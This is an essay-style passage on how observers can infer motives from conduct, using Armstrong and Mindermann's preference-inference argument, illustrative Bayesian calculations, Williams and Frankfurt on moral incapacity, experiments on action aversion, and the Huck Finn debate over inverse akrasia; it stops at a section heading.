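Who is right matters much less for working out motives than one might expect. In her *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma recommends that economists ascribe preferences solely to capture people's choices, and then ask which mental states best explain the patterns they find. The friends of the man with the gun already know what he chose and want to know why he chose it.

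In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) argue that economists should treat mental states such as preferences and beliefs as scientists treat electrons, as real phenomena that nobody can observe directly. It seems reasonable to think about motives this way too. Physicists have excellent evidence for electrons from their effects, and one might hope that enough evidence about a person's conduct would reveal his motives in the same way.

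### Opposite desires behind the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a reason to doubt that anyone could ever infer motives from conduct alone. They were interested in machines that learn what people want by watching them, but their argument also applies to human observers.

One of their examples is a game of poker. Alice has a full house, kings and tens, and must decide whether to call Bob's bet or fold. Only four tens would beat her, and Bob is very unlikely to have them, but he has been playing this hand with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win big. In that case she calls because she takes his confidence as a sign that he has the four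 tens, and so expects to lose. The two desires are opposites in this hand, but they lead to the same act because each is paired with a different way of judging Bob's cards.

Their general argument uses three ideas. A policy, π, lists what a person would do in every possible situation. A reward function, R, scores every act in every situation from −1 to 1 by how much the person wants it. A planner, p, turns those wants into conduct, and contains all the person's skill, bias and stupidity. A planner and a reward function together explain a policy if p(R) = π, which means that someone with those wants and that way of pursuing them would behave exactly as this person does.

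Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. No real observer knows this much. They prove that even with this knowledge, any reward function can be paired with some planner to produce the policy. The proof is short because one possible planner ignores the person's wants and just follows the policy.

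A more interesting planner gets everything backwards. For any planner p, they define an opposite planner, −p, which treats every reward as if it were its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If we give this planner the opposite reward as well, the two minus signs cancel:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

If p is perfectly rational, then −p always chooses the act that is worst by the person's own standards. Suppose a woman spends her life feeding the hungry. One explanation is that she wants them to eat and is good at getting what she wants. Another is that she wants them to starve, but always chooses the act that serves her aim worst. We could not tell these explanations apart by observing more of her behaviour, because both predict the same act in every situation.

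Asking her wouldn't help either, because her answer is also behaviour. If she says she wants to feed the hungry, the policy includes saying so, and both explanations account for it.

Preferring the simpler explanation, as scientists do when choosing among the infinitely many curves that pass through a set of points, doesn't necessarily rule out the second explanation, however ridiculous it seems. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. On this measure, simplicity doesn't favour the kind woman over the perverse one, since it takes only a few extra characters to put a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward.

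It also favours some explanations that nobody would accept. One is that a person has no desires and his whole policy is built in. Another is that he gets a reward of 1 for whatever he does and 0 for anything else, and always chooses the act with the highest immediate reward. This second explanation implies that everybody wants to do exactly what they do and nobody ever makes a mistake.

These silly explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. Any planner and reward function that explain a policy contain enough information to generate it, so they can't be much simpler than the policy itself. The silly ones add almost nothing to it. A sensible explanation needs much more information, because it must include where the person goes wrong and by how much. Experimenters have found that irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, affect how much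 they will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's wants and mistakes would have to include many such details.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step informally but do not prove it. The results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since one can always rig a language to make a favourite explanation short. But even if a sensible account of the woman turned out to be quite short, simplicity would not rule out the account of her as perverse, which is its exact opposite and would be nearly as short.

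### What restores the inference

People often agree when they judge one another's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These assumptions need not be moral, but nobody can derive them from observation alone.

The most basic assumption is that people are fairly good at getting what they want. Researchers who design machines to learn human preferences often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they make mistakes but choose an option more often the more they value it. This rules out the perverse woman, who would have to act against her own standards every time.

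The assumption is too strong for real people, because many of their mistakes are not random. A weak-willed teacher might stay on the couch every evening for a month, although he judges that he should start grading papers. An observer who assumes noisy rationality will mistake his weakness of will for a lack of motivation, concluding that he would rather watch television and perhaps that he doesn't care about grading at all.

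To infer what someone wants, it is often better to assume that he is making a particular mistake. *Revealed mistakes and revealed preferences* gives the example of someone betting for berries. After a coin comes up heads six times in a row, he chooses to get blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, he chooses the reverse. If he mistakenly believes, as many gamblers do, that a run is likely to end, he is assigning blueberries to the result he thinks more likely, so he must prefer them. If he just enjoys betting on a change, his choices reveal nothing about which berries he prefers. An observer therefore has to assume that he is wrong about coins to infer his preference from these bets.

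Other assumptions concern what people want. Few people want strangers to starve, and many want them to eat, so we have good reason to think the woman who feeds the hungry is kind. But observers don't all start from the same assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study that found systematic differences between American and Indian explanations of the same behaviour. Two observers could therefore watch the same man equally carefully and infer different motives.

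It also helps to know how someone reached a decision. If Alice worked out the odds from the cards and called because she expected to win, she wanted the money. If she studied Bob's behaviour and called because she expected to lose, she was interested in Bob rather than the money. We could also watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but that would reveal her desires only if we assumed that she understood the rules of poker and was trying to get what she wanted.

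These assumptions are mostly uncontroversial, and the theorem doesn't show that nobody can ever know anybody's motives. The case of the perverse woman shows that assumptions are needed, but there is no reason to take it seriously. The rival explanations of what the man with the gun did, however, are all ordinary.

### A calculation with invented numbers

The man's friends can express their assumptions as probabilities and combine them using Bayes' rule. For each explanation, they multiply its probability beforehand by the probability of what they observed if that explanation were true. They then divide each result by the sum of the results, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. All the numbers below are invented for illustration.

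Suppose his friends consider three explanations before he takes aim, having already allowed for his claim to have no morals. They give a probability of 0.3 to his having some moral concern, whether or not he is also squeamish. They give 0.5 to his having no moral concern but being prone to fear or squeamishness, and 0.2 to his having neither. They think that he would hesitate to shoot with a probability of 0.6 if he had moral concern, 0.4 if he had only fear or squeamishness, and 0.05 if he had neither. "Hesitating" here includes not shooting at all. (How long he takes is a separate kind of evidence, and harder to interpret.)

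If he hesitates, the friends multiply 0.3 by 0.6 to get 0.18 for moral concern. They get 0.20 for fear or squeamishness and 0.01 for neither. These add up to 0.39, so the probability of moral concern, given that he hesitates, is 0.18 divided by 0.39, or about 0.46.

| | Moral concern | Only fear or squeamishness | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability before he aims | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
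| Chance that he would hesitate | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Probability if he hesitates | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Probability if he doesn't hesitate | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.31 |

His hesitation is evidence of moral concern, but with these numbers it is still slightly more likely that he is only afraid or squeamish. Mainly, it makes it very likely that he feels at least one of these.

The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a rival is true. The probability that he would hesitate is 0.6 if he has moral concern and 0.3 if he has none. The 0.3 is the average of 0.4 and 0.05, weighted by how likely the friends think each explanation is. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2, so his hesitation doubles the odds that he has moral concern, from 3:7 to 6:7. A more cynical friend, who started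 at 0.1 and divided the rest between the other explanations in the same proportions, would end at about 0.18.

Now suppose that the setting rules out fear and squeamishness as reasons for hesitating, perhaps because he would kill the stranger by pressing a silent button far away. A man with no moral concern would then hesitate with a probability of only 0.05, even if guns and blood usually upset him. The likelihood ratio rises from 2 to 12, and if he hesitates, the probability of moral concern rises to about 0.84. The same behaviour is now much better evidence of moral concern because the main rival explanation no longer predicts it.

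Watching him fail to shoot a second time in the original setting would help much less, because if squeamishness stopped him the first time, it would probably stop him again.

If he shoots the stranger for money without hesitating in the original setting, the probability of moral concern falls only from 0.3 to about 0.20. The drop is small because the friends assumed that someone with moral concern would fail to hesitate four times in ten, perhaps because he wanted the money much more or acted before he had time to think. A court may still need to know only that he fired.

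Ruling out fear and squeamishness barely helps the friends show that he lacks moral concern. If he presses the silent button without hesitating, the probability of moral concern is about 0.15, not much lower than before. They would learn far more from a situation in which people with moral concern almost always hesitate. If the 0.6 were 0.95, firing without hesitating would reduce the probability of moral concern to about 0.03. For shooting a stranger, 0.95 may well be the more realistic figure, in which case a man who fires at once gives strong evidence that he lacks moral concern.

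This figure is an assumption about how people turn their motives into conduct. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise argue formally that nobody can say how likely a person with a given desire is to perform an act without assuming something about how that person plans. To infer that someone lacks a motive, an observer has to know how often people who have it fail to act on it or show any sign of it. Singer's students give nothing, but this is weak evidence that they don't care about famine, because plenty of people who do care also give nothing. Someone who walks past a child drowning in a shallow pond gives much stronger evidence of not caring, because almost anyone who cared even slightly would at least slow down.

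## What does it show if a self-described amoral person cannot bring himself to kill?

The friends of the man with the gun will probably tell him that he has more morals than he admits. They may say that if neither self-interest nor fear of the police held him back, his conscience must have.

The last step doesn't follow, because something else might have held him back. His failure to shoot also doesn't count against a claim to have no moral beliefs, since someone without them can still pity a stranger. It does count against the claim that he doesn't care whether a stranger dies, but only if he was reluctant because the stranger would die.

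### The gangster who cares for his mother

The philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that anyone who still cared about somebody could be very far from morality. In *Morality* (1972), he imagines an amoralist, someone who rejects morality altogether, and gives the example of a ruthless and rather glamorous film gangster who is good to his mother.

Pomona College's *Amoralism and Subjectivism* (2022), a set of teaching notes on the book, lists the thoughts that such a man must avoid to stay outside morality. He cannot think of acts as permitted or forbidden, so he cannot resent how other people behave. He cannot admire himself as an especially fine person for rejecting morality. He also cannot help other people because they need it.

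The gangster breaks this last condition whenhe looks after his mother because "she needs me". He already has the idea of helping someone because of their need and acts on it, but is capricious about whose needs count. Williams thinks an argument would not make him moral. Someone would have to extend his imagination and sympathies to people he has no tie to, and he would also need a sense of fairness. Williams contrasts him with a psychopath who cares about nobody and so has no sympathy to extend.

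On the broad definition, the gangster has moral motivation because he cares about his mother for her own sake, but he can love her and still shoot strangers for a living. Pantazatos (2007), in *Motivation, Moral Judgement, and the Justification of Morality*, objects that extending a man's sympathies may give him some motive to be moral, but the strength of that motive is arbitrary. A gangster who came to sympathise with strangers might still shoot them and feel only faint regret.

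Joseph Raz makes a stronger claim than Williams. As Edward (2013) explains in *Joseph Raz on the Problem of the Amoralist*, Raz thinks that friendship, or any other close relationship, requires caring about the other person's well-being apart from what one gets out of it. Caring in this way means treating that person as valuable in himself, which Raz regards as part of morality. An amoralist might reply that he values his friends only because they have some quality that most people lack, such as being artists. Raz answers that even then we have no good grounds for placing him outside morality.

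Edward is not convinced. Even if nobody can be a friend without some morality, a person could pursue other things and do without friends. And someone who values only his friends can still ask why he should think everybody else matters. The gangster could ask this too, since he may value his mother simply because she is his.

The man with the gun may have wider sympathies than the gangster, because the person he spared was a stranger. If concern for the stranger stopped him, he already cares about the people Williams wanted the gangster to care about. But we know why the gangster looks after his mother only because Williams tells us, and nobody has told the friends why the man didn't fire.

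### What people would do if nothing were right

In *What Would You Do Without Morality?* (2008), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky told readers to suppose he had proved to them that nothing is right and nothing is forbidden. He asked whether they would still tip cab drivers, whether they would cheat on their partners, and whether they would drag an unconscious child off the train tracks. The next day, in *The Moral Void* (2008), he wrote that they would probably save the child even with no moral justification for it.

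If that is correct, many people are like Joel Marks, who gave up morality but still wants animals not to suffer.

Many readers answered that they would change nothing, often because they already thought that nothing was right or wrong. One reader, who did believe in right and wrong, still expected to pull the child off the tracks and put this down to instinct and habit. Another suspected that people would cheat, steal and murder more but did not want to admit it in public. They were only predicting their own behaviour, and they had chosen to comment on a blog, so their answers are weak evidence about what people in general would do. "Instinct" is also ambiguous. A rescuer might instinctively care about the child, which would be a moral motive, or might just have a habit of grabbing anything about to be run over, which would not.

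Yudkowsky also asked readers to suppose that "all utilities equaled zero", which some took to mean that they would no longer want anything. Several thought they would then do nothing until they died of thirst. Williams distinguishes wanting nothing from rejecting morality in *The amoralist*, the opening chapter of *Morality*. Someone who asks "Why should I do anything?" may be in despair and unable to care about anything, or he may be defying morality in particular. The man with the gun is not in despair, since he wants the money. Even if he has given up morality, he still has desires and aversions, and one of them was strong enough to stop him from killing.

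### Discovering what one cannot do

The self-described amoral person may be able to tell his friends only that he "just couldn't" kill. Williams's *Moral incapacity* (1993) is about remarks like this. We sometimes say, usually as praise, that a person was not capable of doing a certain thing, meaning that her character ruled it out. Williams calls this a moral incapacity and distinguishes it from a psychological one, such as a phobia. Roman Altshuler sets out the distinction in a chapter of Perry and Herrera's *The Moral Philosophy of Bernard Williams* (2013).

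A psychological incapacity is a fact that a person takes into account when deciding what to do. A writer who knows that he can never finish a paper a month before the deadline doesn't consider doing so. He plans around this, much as he plans around the fact that he cannot get to work in five minutes. A would-be murderer who faints at the sight of blood might decide to use poison.

A moral incapacity is the conclusion of deliberation. In Altshuler's example, a constable asks an honest butler whether his master is at home. Many honest people would be willing to lie here, so the butler's honesty doesn't settle the matter in advance. He considers what he would be doing if he said no, and concludes that he cannot say it. He may later treat lying to the police as out of the question and plan around that, but only because he has already reached this conclusion.

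Someone choosing between rice pudding and crème brûlée is just making up her mind, but the butler may also discover that his honesty goes further than he had realised. He cannot simply decide to change it, since in Williams's words "nothing one can lose at will is an incapacity". Taylor (1995), in *Moral Incapacity*, compares this with Peter Winch's discussion of *Billy Budd*, Herman Melville's story in which Captain Vere has a sailor hanged despite believing him innocent before God. Winch found that he could not have done this himself. He thought he had learned something about himself, and did not conclude that Vere was wrong to do it.

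The man with the gun believed that he had no morals, but when he took aim he found that he could not kill. He had never been in such a position when he called himself amoral, so what he learned there may well be better evidence than what he had said about himself.

Even so, Williams's account does not fully support the friends. He uses "moral" broadly, for whatever belongs to a person's character, so a gangster who could never inform on his partners might have a moral incapacity. Williams also says that such an incapacity can be a failing, "for instance a kind of feebleness". The man could therefore have a moral incapacity in this sense without caring about the stranger.

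The man may not even have a moral incapacity. Williams says that someone with a psychological incapacity would fail if he tried, while someone with a moral incapacity will not try. The man did take aim, which looks like the start of an attempt. Clark (1999), in *Moral Incapacity and Deliberation*, thinks Williams's account needs refining to allow for people who begin to do what is morally impossible for them. This seems right, because a person who doesn't yet know he can't do something may well start doing it.

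One might also doubt that the man was really unable to shoot. Williams accepts that people with moral incapacities may give way under torture. The philosopher Gary Watson makes a similar point about agoraphobics, who may leave the house when it is on fire but really are unable to leave it on an ordinary day. The answer hardly matters to anyone interested in motives, because even if the man was merely very unwilling to shoot, his unwillingness outweighed a large sum of money, and the friends would have just as much to explain.

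### The revolutionary who cannot pull the trigger

If the man deliberated at all, it was probably about the money, which favoured shooting. His inability to shoot is therefore hard to count as a moral incapacity if such an incapacity has to be the conclusion of deliberation.

Craig Taylor's counterexample to Williams has the same structure. A revolutionary deliberates and decides to kill a man who has betrayed his group. When the time comes, he finds that he cannot pull the trigger, even though all his deliberation favoured the killing and he has not changed his mind. Taylor thinks this can still be a moral incapacity.

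The revolutionary may even think it his duty to kill. Yudkowsky describes a 1966 study in which the psychologist Georges Tamarin gave 1,066 Israeli schoolchildren the biblical story of Joshua, whose army kills everyone in Jericho. Of these children, 66% approved. Tamarin told 168 other children the same story with a Chinese general in place of Joshua, and only 7% approved. The children were only judging an old story, but their answers show how readily a moral or religious belief can favour killing. A person who holds such a belief but is reluctant to kill may be more humane than his principles.

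Williams's paper already contains a possible reply to Taylor, which is that the deliberation need not take place. On his view, deliberation expresses dispositions the person had all along, so it is enough that he could have reasoned from them to "I can't". Suppose the revolutionary is still attached to the traitor, who once hid him from the police. He could have concluded from that attachment that he cannot kill him, even if the thought never crossed his mind. But if his hand simply locks whenever he holds a gun, he has nothing to reason from, only a fact about himself to plan around.

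Taylor argues that some moral incapacities are basic facts about a person's life and do not involve even a possible deliberation. Clark objects that this view leaves no way to tell them from psychological incapacities, and that Taylor's examples make sense only if we assume some possible deliberation. Taylor replied in 2001, using the example of Huckleberry Finn, that an incapacity is moral because it is connected to a larger pattern of responses in the person's life. In *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012), he argues that many of our everyday moral responses to other people do not depend on any particular moral beliefs about them.

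Taylor's reply is more useful to the friends of the man with the gun. They could easily invent moral reasoning that would have led him to put the gun away, such as "he is a human being like me", but he could have reasoned that way only if he cares about human beings, which is what they are trying to find out. Taylor's reply directs them to the man's other behaviour. His failure to shoot fits a pattern of concern for others if he also stops to help people who have fallen in the street and turns down jobs that would ruin someone, but it fits a pattern of squeamishness if he cheerfully ruins people and can't gut a fish or watch an injection.

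### What a person finds unthinkable

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes similar cases but draws the distinction differently. In one, a mother thinks carefully, concludes that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, and decides to do it. When the moment comes, she cannot bring herself to do it, although she has not reconsidered her reasons.

Frankfurt calls an act unthinkable for a person who cannot bring herself to do it. Zimmerman (1995), in *Responsibility Regarding the Unthinkable*, explains that she may still be able to imagine it. In Zimmerman's example, Connie sees a child in the street, bleeding heavily from his head and screaming for help, while other pedestrians walk past. She can easily picture herself walking past too, but it is not a serious option for her. According to Frankfurt, people like Connie have an aversion to the act that keeps them from willing it,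 and so from doing it.

An agoraphobic person also has an aversion that he cannot overcome, but according to Frankfurt he does not identify with his, as Connie does with hers. He would typically love to be rid of it, while she is wholeheartedly glad to be someone who cannot ignore a bleeding child. Williams likewise says that a person is identified with his moral incapacities. Altshuler adds that if he comes to see such an incapacity as a burden and tries to overcome it, it has already become merely psychological.

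Ton van den Beld, in *Moral Incapacities* (1997), holds that a moral incapacity requires a more active kind of identification. When Martin Luther refused to renounce his writings, he reportedly said that he could do no other, but he also asked God to help him. According to Altshuler, van den Beld infers that people need help to abide by such necessities, which are really principles they actively endorse. By that standard, a man who sincerely endorses no principles cannot have a moral incapacity.

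The friends could therefore ask the man what he thinks of his own reluctance. If he would not want to lose it, Frankfurt would treat it as his own. If he calls himself a coward and goes to a shooting range to practise, the reluctance looks more like a phobia.

But this relies on the man's view of himself, which the friends doubted to begin with. Someone who likes to think of himself as hard may be ashamed of his pity and call it weakness, but it is still pity. If he spared the stranger because he didn't want him to die, he had a moral motive on the broad definition, whether or not he was glad to have it. Whether he identifies with the motive seems to matter more for deciding how much credit he deserves.

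People can also find an act unthinkable for several reasons at once. Zimmerman says he could not torture his cat, and that moral concern is presumably part of the reason, but he doubts it is the main one. He is fond of the cat, and the idea disgusts him in a way he does not regard as moral.

### Squeamishness

Disgust of this kind is the main alternative to the friends' explanation. The man may find shooting someone horrible the way many people find picking up a slug horrible, and he may care as little about the stranger as they do about the slug. Psychologists call one form of this "action aversion", meaning distress at performing an act that looks harmful, separate from concern about its result.

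In *Simulating Murder*, Fiery Cushman, Kurt Gray and colleagues (2012) tested for action aversion by having volunteers carry out pretend attacks, such as firing a fake gun into the experimenter's face. The volunteers knew beforehand that the attacks were harmless. The researchers measured how much the blood vessels in the outer parts of the body tightened, a sign of stress. These vessels tightened more in people who carried out the attacks than in people who watched someone else do so, or who made nonviolent movements that took about the same physical effort.

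Concern for the victim does not easily explain this, since nobody was hurt and people could have imagined a real victim just as well while watching. Performing the act seems to have been unpleasant in itself. If a fake gun can have this effect, a real one presumably can too, so the man with the gun might have felt the same aversion without caring whether the stranger lived.

However, the volunteers did fire the gun. The experiment shows that such acts are stressful, but not that the stress can stop someone who stands to gain a large sum of money. Action aversion may be much stronger when the bullets are real, but no laboratory can test that directly. It is also hard to say what held back soldiers who did not fire in battle.

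Cushman and colleagues also found that people with stronger stress reactions were less willing to endorse harming someone in a moral dilemma. In *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?*, Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) examined this connection more closely. They asked people how upset they would be to see others in pain, such as someone falling down the stairs. They also asked how upset people would be to do things that look harmful but aren't, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a fake stage knife.

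In four experiments, people's aversion to the harmless acts was the better predictor of how strongly they condemned harming someone in a moral dilemma, even when they were judging what another person did. In a fifth experiment, the researchers varied both how unpleasant an act would be to perform and how much suffering it would cause. Each independently made a large difference to how wrong people thought the act was.

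These results make squeamishness a serious explanation of what the man did, but they also make squeamishness harder to separate from morality. If people condemn stabbing partly because they would hate to stab anyone, then squeamishness helps form their moral views. The friends might say that most people's morals are only squeamishness, and that the man has as much of it as anyone.

Being unable to kill does not by itself show that he thinks killing is wrong. Kauppinen (2010), in *Moral Judgment and Volitional Incapacity*, points out that people often want to do things they think are wrong, so thinking an act wrong cannot simply be an aversion to it. People can also have the aversion without the judgement. A medical student may dread cutting into her first corpse and see nothing wrong with it. Even when someone has both, the judgement may not be what stops them. Van den Beld gives the example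 of sex with a corpse, which most people would call a moral abomination. He presumes that most of them are also psychologically incapable of it, and says that this incapacity is "a matter of sheer impotence" and has nothing to do with deliberation.

In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), Jonathan Bennett says that sympathy includes the "shrinking reluctance" people feel to do something that will bring misfortune to someone else. He insists that this is a feeling and not a moral judgement, but it concerns what will happen to the other person. On the broad definition, it is therefore a moral motive if the person cares about the other's misfortune for its own sake. The squeamishness that makes someone reluctant to use a stage knife on an actor is not a moral motive, though it may feel much the same.

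### Telling conscience from squeamishness and fear

The friends can still learn something by changing the situation, even if only in imagination, and asking what the man would do. The table shows roughly what to expect if only one motive stopped him. "Fear" here means that part of him expected to get caught, despite his confidence.

| Change to the situation | Concern for the stranger | Squeamishness | Fear of getting caught |
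| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone else offers to shoot in return for half the money | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts if it seems safer |
| He can kill the stranger with a silent button far away | Doesn't press it | Presses it | Presses it if it seems safer |
| The stranger dies in an accident the next day and he gets the money anyway | Sorry, or torn | Pleased | Pleased |
| A director asks him to fire an unloaded gun at an actor | Does it | Struggles | Does it |
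| He can take a pill that removes his reluctance, then shoot | Refuses | Takes it | Takes it if he thinks his fear is groundless |

The friends would learn more from some of these answers than from others. If the man lets someone else shoot and takes half the money, he can hardly care much about the stranger. But he may still have a narrower conscience. Some people think it is wrong for them to kill but do not feel responsible for what others do. Such a man might refuse to fire or take the money, yet make no effort to save the stranger.

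As in the friends' earlier calculation, refusing to press the silent button would be strong evidence that the man cares about the stranger, while pressing it would be much weaker evidence that he doesn't. One reason is that he can't see the stranger, and a man may feel real pity but only for people he can see.

His feelings afterwards are also evidence, although relief alone is ambiguous, because he may be glad that the stranger is alive or just glad that the ordeal is over. The accident helps to distinguish these because it kills the stranger without requiring the man to do anything, so a man who was only squeamish has nothing to regret. Guilt is more specific evidence. If he still feels guilty a week later about having aimed at someone, a dislike of guns does not easily explain it, and the guilt suggests that he thinks he did something wrong. A man with no moral beliefs could be horrified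 at what he nearly did, but it would be odd for him to feel guilty.

In a discussion below Yudkowsky's *The Moral Void*, one reader explained that he avoids hurting people because their pain becomes his own, through his "mirror neurons" (brain cells that respond both when we do something and when we see someone else do it). A second reader asked whether he would take a pill that let him hurt people without remorse. He said he wouldn't. Someone else said he would take it, and might like to be able to switch the feeling back on.

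The first reader's refusal doesn't fit well with his explanation. If he minded only his own pain, the pill would solve his problem. He may have refused because he also cares about the people he might hurt, although he might just dislike the idea of tampering with his brain.

The friends could avoid that problem by asking the man with the gun whether he would take a safe pill that removed his reluctance to shoot for an hour. If he was only squeamish, he has every reason to take it, just as a sailor might take something for seasickness. If he cares whether the stranger lives, he has a good reason to refuse, because he knows he will shoot once he has taken it. The test's weakness is that he has to predict his own choice. A man who believes he has no morals may wrongly say that he would take the pill, just as he wrongly expected to be able to shoot.

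## How can someone be more moral than he says he is?

If the man with the gun spared the stranger out of pity, he might still tell his friends that he has no morals. He may not have recognised the pity, in which case he is wrong about himself. Or he may know that he felt sorry for the stranger but say that he lost his nerve, in which case he is only misdescribing his motive to his friends.

Philosophers have mostly studied how people fail to recognise their own motives, and mostly through the example of Huckleberry Finn. Psychologists have done more work on how people misdescribe their motives.

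### Huck Finn and the slave hunters

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), Huck, a boy of thirteen or fourteen, drifts down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from his owner, Miss Watson. In chapter 16 they think they are close to Cairo, Illinois, where Jim will be free. Jim's excitement makes Huck realise that he is helping a slave to escape, which everyone he grew up with regards as theft. He feels guilty about Miss Watson, who he thinks has done nothing to deserve this. Then Jim says he will save up to buy his wife and two children, and will get someone to steal the children if their owner won't sell. Huck is shocked on the owner's behalf. He decides to paddle ashore and report Jim, and at once feels "light as a feather".

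As Huck sets off, Jim calls out that Huck is his only friend. Two armed men hunting for runaways stop Huck and ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. He tries to tell them the truth, but he can't get the words out. He says the man is white and keeps them away from the raft with a story about smallpox. Afterwards he feels bad and low, believing he did wrong because he was too weak to do right. He decides to stop bothering about right and wrong and do whatever comes handiest.

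At first, Huck thinks he was taught the right morals too late to live up to them, rather than claiming to have none. But he blames himself for helping Jim escape slavery, which almost any modern reader admires, so his account of himself is worse than he deserves.

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, treats the episode as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, which sympathy wins. He points out that all the reasons are on the side of the bad morality. Huck's conscience gives him principles and arguments about property and about what he owes Miss Watson. When Jim calls him a friend, Huck feels sick, but he doesn't think about what friends owe each other.

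On this reading Huck has a moral motive in the broad sense, because he feels for Jim, but no moral judgement in Jim's favour. Bennett thinks Huck would have done better to let his sympathies correct his principles. The poet Wilfred Owen did something like this when the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into a virtual pacifist. Huck instead gives up on morality, so nothing restrains him when he isn't feeling kind.

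### Himmler's burden

Bennett also wanted an example of someone who follows a bad morality against his sympathies, and he chose Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. In a speech to SS generals at Posen in October 1943, Himmler spoke openly about exterminating the Jews. He said that most of his listeners knew what it was like to see a hundred corpses lying together, or a thousand, and that having endured this and "remained decent fellows" had made them hard. Bennett takes him to be praising men who keep their human sympathies while acting against them. He thinks Himmler was such a man himself, and that the conflict gave him nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor attributed to a divided mind.

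Holton argues in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn* that this reading of Himmler is completely wrong. Earlier in the same speech, Himmler said that the SS must be honest, decent and loyal to people of their own blood "and to no one else". He called his victims "human animals" and said that to worry about them would be a crime against German blood. He was already discussing his stomach pains with his fiancée in 1928, long before he murdered anyone, and he blamed them on the strain of constantly disciplining himself. Holton finds no evidence that he ever sympathised with the people he killed.

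Holton seems to be right about this. Himmler told his doctor that destroying the Jews would be a great burden for him, but a man who wants to see himself as noble has an obvious reason to say that killing distresses him. An observer who doubts people when they make themselves sound worse than they are should be at least as suspicious of a murderer who makes himself sound sensitive.

The idea that sympathy and moral judgement can conflict is not much weaker without the Himmler example. Bennett gives a more ordinary case, in which a sick child clings to his mother and screams when she tries to hand him to the doctor. She feels for him and hands him over anyway. It is harder to say whether a person can act on sympathy without any sense that he might be doing right.

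### Acting rightly against one's own judgement

Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder think people can be more moral than they say they are. They coined the term "inverse akrasia" for doing the right thing against one's own best judgement. It is weakness of will in which the judgement is mistaken and the weakness leads to a better act. Many cases are of little interest, such as when someone thinks he ought to denounce his neighbour to the secret police but does the right thing only because he is too lazy to go through with it.

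Arpaly thinks Huck is different because he acts for a moral reason. As he travels with Jim, he keeps taking in evidence that Jim is a person much like himself, though he never stops to think about it. In chapter 15 he surprises himself by apologising to Jim. Arpaly compares him with people who hold liberal views but cross the road when someone of another race approaches. Huck is the reverse, a racist by conviction who reacts to Jim as an equal. She thinks he can't betray Jim largely because he has come to see him as a person, even though the belief that he is doing right is not "anywhere in his head".

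Craig Taylor argues in *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* that Huck gains a sense of Jim's humanity by helping him, rather than helping him because he has already sensed it.

If Arpaly is right, Huck's own account of what he did deserves very little weight. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* describes a family of theories that generalise this point. On these theories, in cases like Huck's, a person's conduct is a better guide to what he truly cares about than his misguided judgement is, even if he doesn't know that he cares or doesn't endorse caring.

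A single act can still mislead. Arpaly notes that Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, suffered frequent attacks of compassion for the regime's victims. He called them weakness of will, blamed them on tiredness, and got over them fairly easily. Suppose he had once given in and let a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Even if he had acted for the same reason as Huck, Arpaly would give him hardly any credit, because his compassion was so shallow. She suggests three rough signs of how deeply someone cares: what he feels, what he notices, and how much it takes to stop him. An observer can look for all of these without accepting the person's own description of himself.

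### Could Huck have done right by accident?

Johnson King (2018) objects in *Trying to Act Rightly* that a person who has no idea he is doing right can only be doing it by accident. She imagines a dancer whose improvised piece happens to be a perfect rendering of Gray's *Elegy* in semaphore. The dancer intends every movement, and those movements make the piece a rendering of the poem, but she knows neither semaphore nor the *Elegy*, so she has performed the poem by accident. In the same way, even if Huck is moved by exactly the feature that makes helping Jim right, he has done right by accident if he has no idea that it is right.

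Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that an accidentally right act lacks moral worth, the special kind of credit that interested Kant. Johnson King argues that if Huck has no inkling that he is doing right, his act is right only by accident and so lacks moral worth. But if he has some inkling, Arpaly cannot use him as an example of someone who has none.

Holton has a counterexample to her principle. To turn a corner, a cyclist first twists the handlebars briefly the wrong way, which makes the bicycle lean into the turn. Most cyclists don't know they do this, but they learned to do it and do it reliably, so it can hardly be an accident. Coates (2021), in *Moral Worth and Accidentally Right Actions*, also defends the view that acting for the reasons that make an act right is enough. He argues that such acts stop looking accidental once we consider conditional reasons.

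The argument matters less for inferring motives than for assigning praise. In another of Johnson King's examples, someone promises to come to a friend's gig at a coffee shop and forgets. He goes there that evening anyway, because he wants coffee and the shop gives most of its profits to charity. He keeps his promise by accident, but his wish to help the poor is a real and good motive. Huck could likewise have done right by accident and still have acted for Jim's sake, which would be enough for moral motivation in the broad sense.

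### Huck's later cruelty

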